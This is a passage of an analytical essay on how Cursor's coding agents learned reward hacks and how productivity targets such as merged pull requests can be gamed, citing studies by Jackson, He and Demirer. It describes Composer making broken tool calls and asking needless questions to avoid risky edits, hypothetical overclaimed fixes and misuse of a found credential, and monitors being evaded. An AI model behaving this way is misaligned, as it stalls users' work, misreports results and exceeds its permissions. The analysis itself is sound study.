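Cursor hasn't published its reward values, but hypothetical ones show why a broken call could earn a higher reward than an honest attempt. Suppose success earns +1, failure −1 and a discarded example 0. If the chance of success is *p*, an honest attempt earns *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, on average. A broken call is discarded and earns 0, which is higher whenever *p* is below one half.

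| Chance of success | Honest attempt | Broken call, discarded | Broken call, scored as −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | +0.6 | 0 | −1 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 30% | −0.4 | 0 | −1 |
| 10% | −0.8 | 0 | −1 |

Cursor fixed the problem by including broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call scores −1, a real attempt has a higher expected score whenever its chance of success is above zero. A smaller penalty would only have reduced the problem. At −0.5, for example, a broken call would still have the higher expected score on tasks with less than a 25% chance of success.

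Jackson and colleagues describe the broken calls as deliberate, but training could produce them even if the model doesn't plan them. Most honest attempts at hard tasks fail, so training makes such attempts less likely. Broken calls are excluded from training, so they are never penalised and gradually become more common relative to honest attempts.

The simplified Tab reward has the same structure, since doing nothing earns 0, which is more than the expected reward for a risky attempt. Cursor wants this behavior from Tab because a user who sees no suggestion can keep typing, but a broken call doesn't help a user who has asked an agent to fix a bug.

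### Needless questions

Composer learned to avoid risky edits in a similar way, by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward depends on the edits it makes, and it couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written. According to Jackson and colleagues, this incentive never reversed because of a quirk in the reward function, so without a correction Composer would have edited less and less. Cursor noticed the change through monitoring and modified the reward function to stabilise the editing rate, but it doesn't say what it modified.

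Needless questions are harder to correct than broken calls because some questions are useful. If the shop's developer writes only "fix the export", Composer might reasonably ask whether the accountants want New York dates. But asking which file contains the export job wastes her time when there is only one candidate. A penalty on every question would discourage both kinds of question, and might bring back edits that nobody wanted.

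A possible solution is to reward the final result of the conversation and subtract a small penalty for each question. With the same invented rewards and a penalty of 0.2, a question that raises the chance of success from 30% to 80% has an expected reward of 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, compared with −0.4 for editing immediately. A question that leaves the chance at 30% has an expected reward of −0.6, so this reward encourages only the first kind of question. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback on complete outcomes to become more common as agents take on longer tasks, although each model will get less of it.

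Avoiding risky edits can also make retention look better. Suppose an agent gets 60 easy requests, where 90% of edits last, and 40 risky ones, where half do. If it edits every time, 74 of its 100 edits last. If it asks questions about the risky requests and never completes them, 54 of its 60 edits last. Retention rises from 74% to 90%, but users get 20 fewer lasting edits.

### Routes that users don't notice

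One exploit changed how often tool calls were invalid and the other changed how often Composer edited code, both of which staff could count. Cursor found the needless questions through its own monitoring, but doesn't say how it found the broken calls. So these examples are good evidence that Cursor can correct an exploit when it tracks the right number, but weaker evidence that users' reactions will reveal one.

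If a coding agent reaches its target in an objectionable way that users never notice, the behavior might not affect any metric that staff watch. This is an inference from how the training works, not a finding by Jackson and colleagues.

This could happen with the export job. Feedback on a Composer edit usually arrives within an hour. By then, the developer may have accepted the special-cased fix and moved on, while the accountant won't see the wrong file until the next day. The overclaimed fix could score even higher, because a user who believes the full test suite passed has less reason to send a dissatisfied reply. Training would then reward the false report as well as the incomplete fix.

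Training could also favour the found-credential fix. Suppose an honest attempt has a 60% chance of success because the agent is unsure how the shop stores its times, and using the credential to read the live database raises the chance to 90%. With the invented rewards, the honest attempt earns an average reward of 0.2, and using the credential earns 0.8.

If the developer notices the misuse with probability *q*, and the run then scores −1 even if the code is right, the credential route has an expected score of 0.8(1 − *q*) − *q*, or 0.8 − 1.8*q*. This falls below 0.2 only if she notices more than a third of the time. She probably wouldn't, because nothing in the code would make her suspicious. More users wouldn't solve the problem, since more data would only make the training system's estimate of which route scores higher more accurate.

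Cursor could have monitor models read the runs, as it did when it trained Composer 2.5, and lower the reward when they find misuse. Detection would then depend much less on users. But the monitors' judgements would also become a target, and training could favour misuse that the monitors fail to recognise.

### Usage targets and leaderboards

Employers can put similar pressure on people. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) mentions that Shopify made effective use of AI "a fundamental expectation" of every employee, and that Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt the tools. An engineer whose job depends on using an agent can meet the requirement by starting one every morning and discarding the result.

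Leaderboards that rank developers by these counts have the same weakness. Imagine that three developers at the shop each fix a bug like the one in the export job:

- One opens a single pull request with the proper fix and tests for both summer and winter.
- Another splits the same work into three pull requests.
- A third merges a special-cased fix, reverts it when the accountant complains, and then merges the proper fix.

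If each revert is its own pull request, a leaderboard of merged pull requests gives them scores of 1, 3 and 3. A leaderboard of accepted lines would favour whoever accepted the most verbose code. Such rankings can change how the team works even if nobody is dishonest, because people can see which habits raise their rank.

### A company that asked for twice as many pull requests

He and colleagues studied a mid-sized software company that set such a target. In June 2025, its chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

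The company reached its target in the tenth month. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month, a factor of 2.09. The company's own measure, which counts only merged pull requests and includes months when an engineer produced none, rose by a factor of 2.31.

To estimate how much of this was due to AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they first used the tools with the change over the same months among coworkers whose use stayed the same. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started and kept rising with use, reaching about 1.46 times the earlier level by April 2026. Two stricter methods gave average effects of roughly 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. Developers also chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the size of the effect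 is uncertain.

The researchers looked for signs that developers had gamed the target. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%, whereas splitting work should have made pull requests smaller. Bug fixes and new features grew faster than the total, so the extra pull requests weren't mainly routine maintenance. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the increase. Output changed little when the company announced the target, and rose mainly after each developer began to use AI.

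This is fairly strong evidence against crude gaming, but it doesn't show that the company produced twice as much useful software. AI tools may write longer code for the same job, and they give pull requests more regular titles, which affects how the researchers sorted them by type. He and colleagues acknowledge that none of their checks measures what the added code achieves. They had no similar company without a target, so they couldn't separate the target's effect from that of other changes across the company.

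A usage target would have made the results look much better still. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code per developer rose about 20-fold, from $42 to $856, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold.

### Flat merge and revert rates

The usual signs of quality barely changed. He et al. describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it fell from 91% to 85%. The share of pull requests that were reverts also fell slightly. Developers opened more pull requests for bug fixes after merging AI-written ones, but pull requests for new features increased by almost the same amount.

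But the way the company reviewed code changed considerably. The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times over the early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times.

| Share of pull requests with | Start of study | End of study |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

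If the starting percentages are about right for early 2025, 11 of every 100 pull requests at that time had no human review. By April 2026, there were 310 pull requests for every 100 in early 2025, and about 99 of the 310 had no human review. People commented on more pull requests than before (about 65, up from 39), but many more changes went through without human comments. The merge rate was nearly the same at both times, but a merge had become much weaker evidence that a colleague had looked at the code.

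Reviewers still scrutinized the AI-written code. After the target was in place, these pull requests took about 20% longer than comparable ones to go from first human review to merge or closure, and received about 9% more human comments. They were also about as likely as other pull requests to have a human reviewer, so the decline in human review affected both kinds.

The flat revert rate is some evidence that quality didn't suddenly collapse, but more faults may have gone unnoticed because fewer people looked at each change. The study had no records of incidents or of how agents did their work, so it can't show whether developers under pressure accepted approaches they would otherwise have refused.

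### More code than releases

Coding activity can rise much faster than the output of finished software, even when activity isn't a target. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combined public GitHub data with Microsoft's usage records for more than 100,000 developers. The study matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same calendar week a year earlier, and compared what the two did next.

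They estimated the combined effect of inline completion tools, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work on their own.

| Measure | Level after adopting all three, compared with none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to human bottlenecks, since people still have to review the code and prepare it for release. In their model, the output of each stage depends on the work that arrives from the stage before, *X*, and on human effort, *H*. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that having more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. If we simplify the model by giving *X* and *H* equal weight, output is:

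*Y* = (½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

When *X* and *H* are both 1, output is also 1. From there, if people put in no more effort, doubling *X* raises output by only 21%, and even unlimited *X* raises it by no more than 26%.

More new apps appeared in most of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, including Apple's and Google's, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet. The data aren't enough to tell which.

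The study wasn't a randomised trial, and it leaves out most software that companies build for their own use. GitHub releases are also an imperfect measure of delivery, because many teams update an online service without publishing a release. The exact numbers may not apply to a particular company, but the differences between them are large.

These results give managers who want a target a reason to avoid lines of code, which grew the most and are furthest from what customers receive. Merged pull requests are closer to delivery, but He and colleagues recommend pairing a target like this with targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly. The review targets would have drawn attention to the fall in human review at the company they studied. But reviewers could meet a target for written comments by typing "lgtm", so someone would still have to read a sample of the reviews.
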